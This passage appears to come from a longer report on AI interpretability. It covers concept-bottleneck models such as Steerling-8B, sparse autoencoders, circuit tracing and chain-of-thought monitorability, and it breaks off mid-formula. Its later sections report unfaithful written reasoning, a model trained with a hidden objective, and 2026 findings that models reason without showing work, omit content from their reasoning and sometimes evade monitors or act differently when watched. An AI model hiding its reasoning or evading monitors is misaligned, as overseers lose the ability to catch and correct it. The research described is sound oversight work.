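Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, applied a much milder restriction to a much larger network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer just before its output. It is a diffusion model, so it fills in hidden tokens, 64 at a time in any order, instead of always writing the next one.

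No list of concepts existed for text in general, so the company made one. A language model wrote about 500 million tags for 44 million short passages. Software grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". A smaller model then assigned concepts to all 11 billion passages in the training data.

These labels apply to a whole passage, while the network works on tokens. If the network gives a concept the probability $k_t$ at token $t$, training compares the passage's label with

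$$1-\prod_t(1-k_t),$$

the probability that the concept appears at least once, treating the tokens as independent. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, the result is $1-0.9\times0.8\times0.5=0.64$. One confident token is enough to satisfy the label.

Just before the output, an ordinary transformer has a list of numbers $h$ that summarizes everything it has computed at that position. Steerling splits this list into three parts:

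$$h=\hat k+\hat u+r.$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of the labeled concepts, $\hat u$ is a weighted sum of 101,196 further concepts that the network develops without labels, and $r$ is whatever remains. The network's score for a possible output token $y$ is the product of $h$ with a list of weights $W_y$, so the score splits in the same way:

$$\text{score}(y)=\hat k\cdot W_y+\hat u\cdot W_y+r\cdot W_y.$$

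The software can therefore report exactly how much each concept raised or lowered the score of a word. In the final version, at most 32 labeled and 128 unlabeled concepts contribute at any position. A user can also see which prompt words mattered and retrieve similar passages from the training data, although similarity does not prove they caused the output.

Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens. On seven standard benchmarks it averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size averaged about 58%. Madsen and colleagues describe this as within about 10% of the other models, all of which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling beat LLaMA2 and an early DeepSeek model but was almost 16 points behind OLMo 2, the strongest of the six.

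The gap was larger after Guide Labs trained Steerling to follow instructions. Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different and generally harder set of six benchmarks, roughly a quarter below the average of about 45% for five of the same competitors. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the companies trained their models to follow instructions.

Neither comparison isolates the concept layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in data, design and computation. Steerling's lower training budget could explain much of the gap. Guide Labs also hid too many tokens late in the main training run, a mistake unrelated to readability, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. A final stage of training raised the score above that peak. Measuring the concept layer's effect properly would require training the same 8-billion-parameter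 network on the same data without it.

### Whether the cost grows with scale

The compute multiplier $m$ turns a cost in loss into a cost in computation, because a readable network's reducible loss is $m^{\alpha}$ times as high at equal computation. If it is 1% higher and $\alpha=0.05$, then

$$m=1.01^{1/0.05}=1.01^{20}\approx1.22.$$

The readable network needs 22% more computation to catch up. A company planning to spend \$1 billion on a training run would have to spend another \$220 million. The 22% figure depends heavily on the exponent, and the later estimates of 0.16 to 0.18, which allow for a floor, give much smaller increases.

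| Reducible loss is higher by | Multiplier if α = 0.05 | Multiplier if α = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 1.8 |

If weight-sparse networks followed the same curve as ordinary ones but needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to reach the same loss, then at equal computation their reducible loss would be 26% to 41% higher with $\alpha=0.05$, and two to three times as high with $\alpha=0.17$.

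A single multiplier makes sense only if the penalty for interpretability stays the same as networks grow. Guide Labs claimed that it does, calling interpretability a "fixed tax" in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025). The paper plotted loss against computation for networks with and without a concept layer and reported that the lines were essentially parallel. Parallel lines here mean a constant ratio between the two losses, and so a roughly constant multiplier.

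Madsen and colleagues repeated the test more carefully. They trained next-token predictors and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each of four computation budgets, they trained networks of several sizes and found the size with the lowest loss. They fitted power laws to those best results. The table gives the exponents for how fast loss falls and how fast the best network size grows with computation, along with the estimated loss floor from a separate fit.

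| Network | Loss exponent | Size exponent | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.060 | 0.528 | 1.86 |
| Next-token with concepts | 0.070 | 0.621 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.632 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.072 | 0.686 | 1.94 |

They concluded that the concept layer causes a small, fixed offset and no growing penalty. The results support the lack of a growing penalty better than they support a fixed offset. If the offset in loss were a fixed percentage, the loss exponents with and without concepts would be equal, but they differ in both pairs by more than the reported uncertainty. Loss falls faster with concepts, so every tenfold increase in computation improves the concept network's loss relative to the ordinary one by about 2% for next-token networks and 4% for diffusion.

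Madsen and colleagues do not believe the literal reading of this, which is that the penalty shrinks and readable networks eventually outperform ordinary ones. They point out that the list of concepts is the same size in every network, so it accounts for about 89% of all parameters in the smallest one, compared with 4% in Steerling. The smallest concept networks therefore do unusually badly, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is.

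This explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the evidence against a growing penalty. A handicap that fades with size could hide a penalty that slowly grows, and four budgets are too few to separate the two. The estimated floors show how uncertain the fits are. Both next-token networks predict the same text, and a concept layer cannot make that text more predictable, yet the estimated floor drops from 1.86 to 1.19. The 90% interval for the lower figure runs from 0.49 to 1.59.

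The range of sizes is also a problem. The study's stated range is three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets differ by a factor of only about 17 for the ordinary networks and about 31 for the concept networks. Steerling used roughly 250 times as much computation as the largest of these budgets, and the study includes no ordinary counterpart for it.

Steerling provides a test of the forecast for concept networks. The fit with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. Above the estimated floor of 1.94, that is about 16% more reducible loss than predicted. An exponent of 0.17 implies that Steerling only reached the loss predicted for a model trained with about 40% as much computation. That figure is rough, because the floor is so uncertain and because Guide Labs changed the data and the training schedule for the large run. Still, it suggests that results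 from small networks cannot yet predict a large network's computation needs to within a factor of two.

The curves and Steerling's benchmark scores would probably reveal a collapse in performance if concept layers caused one at larger sizes, and they show no sign of it. But this evidence shows only that the penalty did not visibly grow over a narrow range of sizes.

### What the concept layer leaves unreadable

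The small loss in performance is less surprising given how little the concept layer restricts the network. Steerling's 32 transformer layers work in the usual opaque way, and the model splits their output into concepts only afterwards. If the software reports that a concept about drug interactions raised the score of the word "stop" in a medical answer, the user learns that the concept contributed, but not why the network activated it or whether the network represented the patient's prescription correctly. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

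The leftover part, $r$, is an even larger loophole. Guide Labs defines it as whatever the concepts fail to capture, so the three parts always add up to the original $h$. When Steerling runs normally, its output stage receives exactly the same numbers as it would without the split. Training pushes the network to use its concepts by sometimes dropping $r$ at random and often substituting the correct concepts for the predicted ones, but nothing forces a particular prediction to go through the concepts.

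Ismail and colleagues had described a stricter design without $r$, in which every prediction had to go through labeled or unlabeled concepts. Madsen and colleagues tested this design in a network of about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four continuations, accuracy was about 31% without $r$ and 36% with it. Guessing gives 25%, so removing $r$ eliminated almost half of the network's advantage over chance. Madsen and colleagues kept $r$, partly because they did not know how this loss would compound at larger scale. The scaling study therefore measured the performance penalty of the looser design, and it doesn't show that the penalty of a strict bottleneck stays fixed as networks grow.

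Before instruction training, concepts made up about 88% of the total size of the contributions to Steerling's output, by the company's measure. This figure combines labeled and unlabeled concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output depends on concepts that were named before training began.

Labels may also fail to describe what drives the output. The concept loss trains the network to detect that a passage is about publishing, for example, but doesn't by itself require the network to use that information when generating text. Guide Labs tested the connection by steering, which means adding the numbers that represent a concept to the network's internal state to make it write about that concept. A language model graded the results for 72 random concepts on a scale from 0 to 2.

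| Method | Concept present | Quality of text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after the final stage | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering worked to some extent, which means that many of the labels do influence the output. After the main training run, it was unreliable for rarer concepts, and roughly a third of these never became active however strongly the researchers steered. Steering improved when they added a training phase that directly rewarded the network for responding to it, which suggests that training on labels alone had not been enough to connect them to the output. Naming the concept in the prompt had a weaker effect than steering but produced much better text.

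In another experiment, the smaller network had to rely entirely on its own predicted concepts during main training. The words each concept promoted then matched its label much less well, with the rating falling from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. Leakage could explain this, since a network free to set its own concept values can use them for other purposes. Steerling kept a rating of about 3.8 because it was given the correct concepts half the time for most of its training, and not at all near the end.

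Guide Labs also asked people to rate how well concept names fit lists of words typical of each concept. Automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This is reassuring about the names, though the ratings covered only 34 concepts. The trust claim depends on whether reading Steerling's concepts helps users catch more of its errors, which the ratings do not show.

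### What "readable" means for a language model

In August 2026 Rudin said that nobody yet knows what interpretability means for large language models. She had spent years arguing that readable models need not perform worse. The two positions are consistent, because her argument was strongest for tabular data, where a person can follow a short rule list from start to finish.

No language model offers anything like that, so researchers have adopted narrower definitions. Gao and colleagues counted the connections needed for a simple task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a single weight has a short description. Madsen and colleagues required an exact account of how named parts contribute to the output, with any unexplained remainder reported. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a broad survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the standards of interpretability research as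 still evolving.

The extra computation a readable network needs depends largely on the definition of "readable." If the network only has to split its last step into concepts and a remainder, the increase may be modest, although nobody has measured it at Steerling's size. If people must be able to trace a computation connection by connection, the only direct estimate is 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for small networks that write simple Python. Rudin's claim that readability requires little sacrifice has therefore not yet been clearly tested on language models. A company that says its language model is interpretable with almost no sacrifice should first have to specify what a person can read in it and which mistakes that would help the person catch.

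## Two substitutes for a readable architecture: later explanation and written reasoning

A developer who is unwilling to build a readable network has two easier options. They can explain an ordinary network after training or, if it is a language model, read the reasoning it writes before its answer.

Rudin rejected explanations of black boxes on principle. She argued that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the black box unnecessary, so any explanation people still need must be wrong somewhere. In her example, an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. She concluded that people can't trust such an explanation, and therefore can't trust the black box either.

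### The argument from 90% agreement

The 10% of cases where the black box and its stand-in give different outputs are less of a problem than they sound, because anyone with access to both can detect them. Software can run both on the same loan applicant and withhold the explanation if the outputs differ. This check misses failures among the other 90%, where the stand-in gives the same output for a different reason. Rudin also made this much stronger objection, using the example of a COMPAS stand-in that used race.

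It also doesn't follow that the black box should be distrusted. Suppose a black box is right about 95% of yes-or-no cases and a stand-in agrees with it on 90%. The stand-in's accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, but the black box's accuracy is 95% regardless. A hospital that measured that 95% on its own patients has a reason to trust the black box even without an explanation. If the stand-in also reaches 95%, the hospital should probably use it instead, as Rudin would recommend.

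Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong treats an incomplete account as a false one. The statement "COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime" leaves out nearly everything about COMPAS, but it is true, and a judge could use it. Rudin partly allowed for this when she suggested calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

A perfect explanation could also be useful. A compiler turns a programmer's source code into machine code that computes the same thing but is almost impossible to read. Someone who recovered the source code from the machine code would have a perfect explanation of it. Rudin noted in passing that a model with a completely faithful explanation would count as interpretable. Her argument therefore leaves open the empirical question of whether anyone can produce such an explanation for a large network.

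### Saliency maps and random weights

In 2018 the usual explanation of an image network was a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered most. The simplest version measures how much the score for a class $c$ changes when pixel $x_i$ changes slightly:

$$M_i=\left|\frac{\partial\,\text{score}_c}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Like the heat maps of chest X-rays, such a map doesn't show what the network does with the highlighted pixels. In Rudin's example, the map explaining why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map explaining why it might show a flute. Researchers often published only the map for the correct label, so readers didn't see the near-identical map for the wrong one.

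Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took a trained image network and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change drastically. Plain gradient maps did change. Guided backpropagation is a popular variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Its maps barely changed when the upper layers were random, and still showed a crisp outline of the object. An edge detector, which involves no learning, produced similar pictures.

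This was good evidence for Rudin's suspicion that a convincing picture can have little to do with the model. Some methods passed, but passing proves little, because a map can depend on the weights and still mislead. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some of the failures were partly due to the task chosen. The experiment therefore counts against particular methods, not against explanation in general.

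### Recovering an algorithm from the weights

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to recover something closer to source code, the algorithms inside a trained network, by studying its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs).

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues did this for a small transformer that they had trained to add two numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap around like hours on a clock. The network converts the inputs $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines of the angles $wa$ and $wb$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$. It combines them, using the identities that students learn in trigonometry, into the sine and cosine of $w(a+b)$. Each candidate answer $c$ then gets the score

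$$\sum_{w}\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

summed over a few values of $w$. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is correct, so the right answer gets the highest score. Nobody had programmed this method into the network. The explanation was nearly complete, and people still learned something from it, because until then only the unreadable version existed.

Language models are much harder to read because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo this. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations $x$ as a long list of features $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from the list:

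$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i,$$

where the first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, the second penalizes active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One of the 34 million features in their largest autoencoder responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in photographs and in text in several languages. When the researchers held that feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude wrote that it was the bridge, so the feature affected the model's output and wasn't just a pattern in the data. But the autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the features in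 the largest one never became active.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the missing part more usefully. They replaced GPT-4's activations at one point in the network with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The compute multiplier $m$ is therefore about 10, so the reducible loss rises by 12% if $\alpha=0.05$ and by 48% if $\alpha=0.17$. The features alone therefore describe a noticeably worse model than the one in use.

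Rudin had warned that an explanation model gives engineers two models to troubleshoot instead of one, and autoencoders did turn out to need troubleshooting of their own. Barez and colleagues list dead features, duplicates, and features that split, absorb one another or change with the random starting point. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data from different starting points, and only about 30% of the features matched. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) applied Adebayo's idea to autoencoders by training them on transformers with random weights. An automatic test rated those features about as interpretable as features from trained transformers. A feature with a sensible label is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned something. The result doesn't show that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was an illusion, because changing that feature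 changed what Claude wrote.

### Circuit tracing in a production model

Features alone do not show how a network gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps in between in *Circuit Tracing*, by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model. The researchers trained a replacement for part of each layer, made of readable features that pass signals to later layers. They then graphed which features activated which others for a single prompt.

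When a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Marcus had wanted people to build in this kind of internal step.

The published coverage figures are modest:

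- In a smaller research model, the replacement's top choice for the next token matched the original's about half the time.
- To make the graph reproduce a given answer exactly, the researchers added error terms for whatever the features missed. These are like the leftover part of Steerling's output.
- The method takes as given where the model directs its attention and doesn't explain why.
- The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding one took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

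The published cases are also successes that the researchers selected. A bank could not explain a million loan decisions this way, though an investigator might use the method on one important failure.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) comes closer to testing whether such tools help people catch problems. Four teams investigated a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the flaw, one of them partly by using sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and did not find it. This is encouraging, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

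### The retreat from full reverse engineering

By then, Google DeepMind's interpretability team was losing confidence in sparse autoencoders. In a March 2025 progress report, Lewis Smith and colleagues compared them with linear probes, which are weighted sums of the raw activations, with weights that researchers fit to labeled examples. The probes were better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

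In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a wider change at DeepMind, from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where researchers could measure progress. It advised researchers to try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the model's chain of thought, and to invent new ones only if these failed. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited a project at Anthropic in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarized his view: the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead, because he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. Nanda had earlier led the modular addition study, which fully succeeded at reverse-engineering a network.

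A year later Anthropic's team had moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had historically focused on understanding networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now favored work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model had misbehaved. The Jacobian lens, a newer tool that fits this aim, uses derivatives to estimate which words an intermediate layer makes the model more likely to produce later, and so which concepts are active in the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported that an improved version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The improved version still produces a list of concepts rather than a description of the model's algorithm.

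The ambitious program continues, and OpenAI, for example, has trained networks to have simpler circuits. But Barez and colleagues, surveying the field in late 2026, found it unclear whether current methods were sufficient for the failures that matter most, and listed false confidence from partial understanding among the risks. On the evidence so far, Rudin was wrong that a useful explanation is impossible in principle, but nobody has produced a complete explanation of a large language model.

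### Reasoning in plain text

Meanwhile, language models had acquired a readable component, though few people had designed it for transparency. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solved more problems when the examples in the prompt included intermediate steps, a technique called *chain of thought* prompting. Its purpose was to raise accuracy, but they noted that the steps a model wrote also suggested how it might have reached its answer. They cautioned that these steps might not capture the model's full computation.

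Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that writing helps because a network can do only so much computation in a single pass. The network writes down an intermediate result, takes it as input and continues from there. If a problem needs more steps than fit into one pass, some of the work has to go through the text, where people can read it.

Some researchers soon saw this as an opportunity for oversight. In August 2022 Tamera Lanham proposed *Externalized reasoning oversight*, in which developers would get models to reason in natural language and then check that reasoning for problems. In 2023 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that agents built on language models would be safer than many alternatives, partly because they store their goals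 and plans in ordinary sentences. Lanham's proposal would work only if the written reasoning reflected what determined the model's answer, so she and others set out to test that.

### Tests of faithfulness

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models by reordering the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

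Later that year, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning affected the answer. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with meaningless filler, and checked whether the answer changed. On a set of algebra problems, reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time, but on three of the eight tasks it did so less than 10% of the time. Larger and more capable models relied on the text less on most tasks, which was an early warning because models were getting larger.

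Companies then began training models to reason at length, which might have made their written reasoning more faithful. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

Circuit tracing gave independent evidence that a model's account of its reasoning can differ from its actual computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path approximated the sum while another computed the last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. In another case, a user asked for help with a calculation involving the cosine of a large number and suggested that the answer was 4. The graph showed the model working backward from 4 to an intermediate value that would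 produce it, but its text presented that value as the result of a calculation.

These tests may understate how useful chain of thought is for oversight. A model can follow a hint or add two small numbers in a single pass, so it doesn't need to write the step down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that the written reasoning is much more informative when the task is too hard to do without it. A dangerous plan with many steps would probably be that hard. How useful chain of thought is for oversight therefore depends on how much models can do without writing.

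### A fragile opportunity

In July 2025, researchers from competing companies, government and universities jointly argued for preserving this readability. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers invest in monitoring chains of thought alongside other safety methods. They acknowledged that this monitoring would miss some misbehavior. They also warned that it might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

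Fragility was a reasonable worry because nothing guarantees that the text stays informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes its informativeness to "good fortune rather than inevitability" and lists several ways to lose it. If developers grade the written reasoning during training, even by accident, they favor text that scores well, whether or not it matches the computation. They could also adopt designs that do more of the reasoning in numbers instead of words.

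At first, measurements of *monitorability* were encouraging. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the term for how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* rated most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable". In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

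OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but took more computation to run. This is also a drawback of transparency, but the developer incurs it with every answer instead of once during training.

### The decline in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still described the models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. Six months later the company released GPT-6 Astra, whose model card, as quoted by The Stack, reported "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Korbak, by then on OpenAI's technical staff, said he was deeply worried because this monitoring was a core part of the company's strategy and "has no good substitute now". Constantin (2026),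 in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper. That paper had asked developers to report such declines, as OpenAI did with Astra.

AISI had expected some decline. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

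The clearest measurement uses mathematics problems that a model must answer without writing out any steps. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's study, says that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI and several developers also reported signs that recent models sometimes evade monitors in tests or behave differently when monitored.

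*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar result on a wider range of tasks. It estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached 30 minutes within months.

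The cause seems closely tied to scaling. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, reported that models do more without written reasoning when the base model, the network before further training, has lower perplexity. Scaling lowers perplexity because it lowers the loss. Some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues called these measures imperfect proxies, but concluded that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

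draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence for the link with perplexity and asked all leading labs to publish their own figures. Both draganover and Hashim also cite a report that Astra has a new architecture. It is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes each token and can therefore do more computation between one written word and the next. If so, the sudden jump may owe as much to a design choice as to scale.

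The decline might be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought $C$ for being informative about the model's output $Y$. The measure is mutual information,

$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output and $H(Y\mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. If yes and no are equally likely, $H(Y)$ is one bit. If the reasoning lets a reader predict the answer with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning supplies 0.53 bits.

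They and their colleagues tested this on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. The training also helped with models that hadn't been altered in this way. But a reader may be able to predict a model's answer from its written reasoning even if that reasoning doesn't show what caused the answer. A model trained this way might still add 36 and 59 by one method and describe another. The result also doesn't show that a model able to solve 40-minute problems internally would write out steps it no longer needs to write.

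### Whether either substitute answers the trust claim

Written reasoning has a better record than later explanation. OpenAI compared monitors with and without access to the reasoning, and access clearly helped. The comparison is close to the right test of the trust claim because it measures which problems a monitor catches. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behavior that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

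However, the monitor in these tests is normally another language model, which AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes as typical practice. An opaque network is therefore assessing whether another network's text looks suspicious, whereas a judge can read a three-rule model directly. Users often can't read the full text themselves, because OpenAI and some other developers show them only a summary. Under Rudin's definition, secrecy alone makes a model a black box.

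Developers do not rely on the written reasoning alone. The Astra system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes the model's underlying alignment as the main protection against harm in this kind of release and monitoring as "an additional layer". This is sensible engineering, but users have to trust a property that nobody can check by inspecting the network. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) agreed with the 2025 warning by Korbak and colleagues and objected that new techniques might make monitoring difficult or impossible.

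The two substitutes also depend on each other more than their advocates once expected. DeepMind's team recommended reading chains of thought before trying more complicated methods on a model's internals. Lindsey, by contrast, cited the growing amount of unwritten reasoning as a reason to develop monitors that inspect activations directly. Linear probes and the Jacobian lens may become good at detecting problems, which would be useful even without a full explanation of the model. Nobody has yet shown that they catch enough serious errors to replace reading the written reasoning.

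Neither substitute is adequate for the decisions that Rudin wrote about. Mirai produces no written reasoning, and a saliency map doesn't show a radiologist how Mirai interpreted the highlighted tissue. A language model could write reasons for refusing a loan, but US lenders must report the factors they actually used. Turpin and colleagues also tested questions about people in ambiguous situations, and found that models gave answers that fit social stereotypes but cited other details in the story as the reasons. A loan applicant would have no way to tell that an explanation had misstated the reasons like this.

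## How the forecasts score and why they went wrong

The 2026 forecast for unwritten reasoning predicted seven-minute tasks by 2028, which was specific enough for everyone to see that it had been too slow. Most forecasts about readable AI gave no number or year, so forecasters could defend them after almost any result.

### Making a forecast checkable

People can check a forecast if it names the system, the task, the measure, the threshold and the date. "Reliable dialogue will need a hybrid" names none of these. Its verdict depends on what counts as a hybrid and what "reliable" means:

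| What counts as a hybrid | Reliable = 95% average success on τ²-bench's telecom tasks | Reliable = under one serious error in 10,000 real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that can call ordinary programs | True: without one, an agent cannot change a customer's account | True, for the same reason |
| A language model held to a script that people wrote | False: GPT-5.2 scored 98.7%, with no such script that OpenAI has disclosed | Undecided: nobody has published the comparison |
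| A network with a symbolic world model that designers built in | False, on the same evidence | Undecided |

The top row is true but nearly trivial, since even the strongest advocates of scale expect a booking agent to use a booking program. The bottom row is closest to what Marcus wanted in 2020. Using evidence for the top row to defend the bottom row replaces the forecast with a weaker one.

The word "need" also makes the claim impossible to prove. One reliable system without a hybrid design would refute it, but however many such systems fail, the next one might succeed. A deadline would allow the claim to be either confirmed or refuted, as in "By December 31, 2027, no agent whose language model chooses every step will reach a pass^8 of 90% on τ-bench's shop tasks, unless a hand-written script limits its choices."

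### Alexander's bet on image models

The blogger Scott Alexander made a bet of this kind in June 2022 and described it three years later in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. OpenAI had just released its image model DALL-E 2, which could draw everything in a description but often combined the parts wrongly. If asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. It lacked compositionality, the ability to build a whole from its parts in the way the description specifies.

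Alexander expected such problems to go away "with a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor replied that the system had no internal world model and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as solving AI in general. They bet $100 on five prompts:

1. A library scene in stained glass: a raven sits on a woman's shoulder and holds a key in its mouth.
2. A factory scene in oils: a man looks at a cat that is wearing a top hat.
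3. A desert scene in digital art: a child rides a llama that has a bell on its tail.
4. A space scene in 3D: an astronaut holds a fox that is wearing lipstick.
5. A cathedral scene in pixel art: a farmer holds a red basketball.

The best model as of June 1, 2025 would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

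| Date | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 (Alexander had claimed 3) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3, by Alexander's own count |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. But Alexander's original guess of a few months was wrong, since models took about two and a half years to pass three prompts. Other forecasters were also too optimistic. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 85 people predicted whether a model would pass by the end of 2023, and Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows their combined forecast at 90%. The answer was no. One common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score,

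$$(p-o)^2,$$

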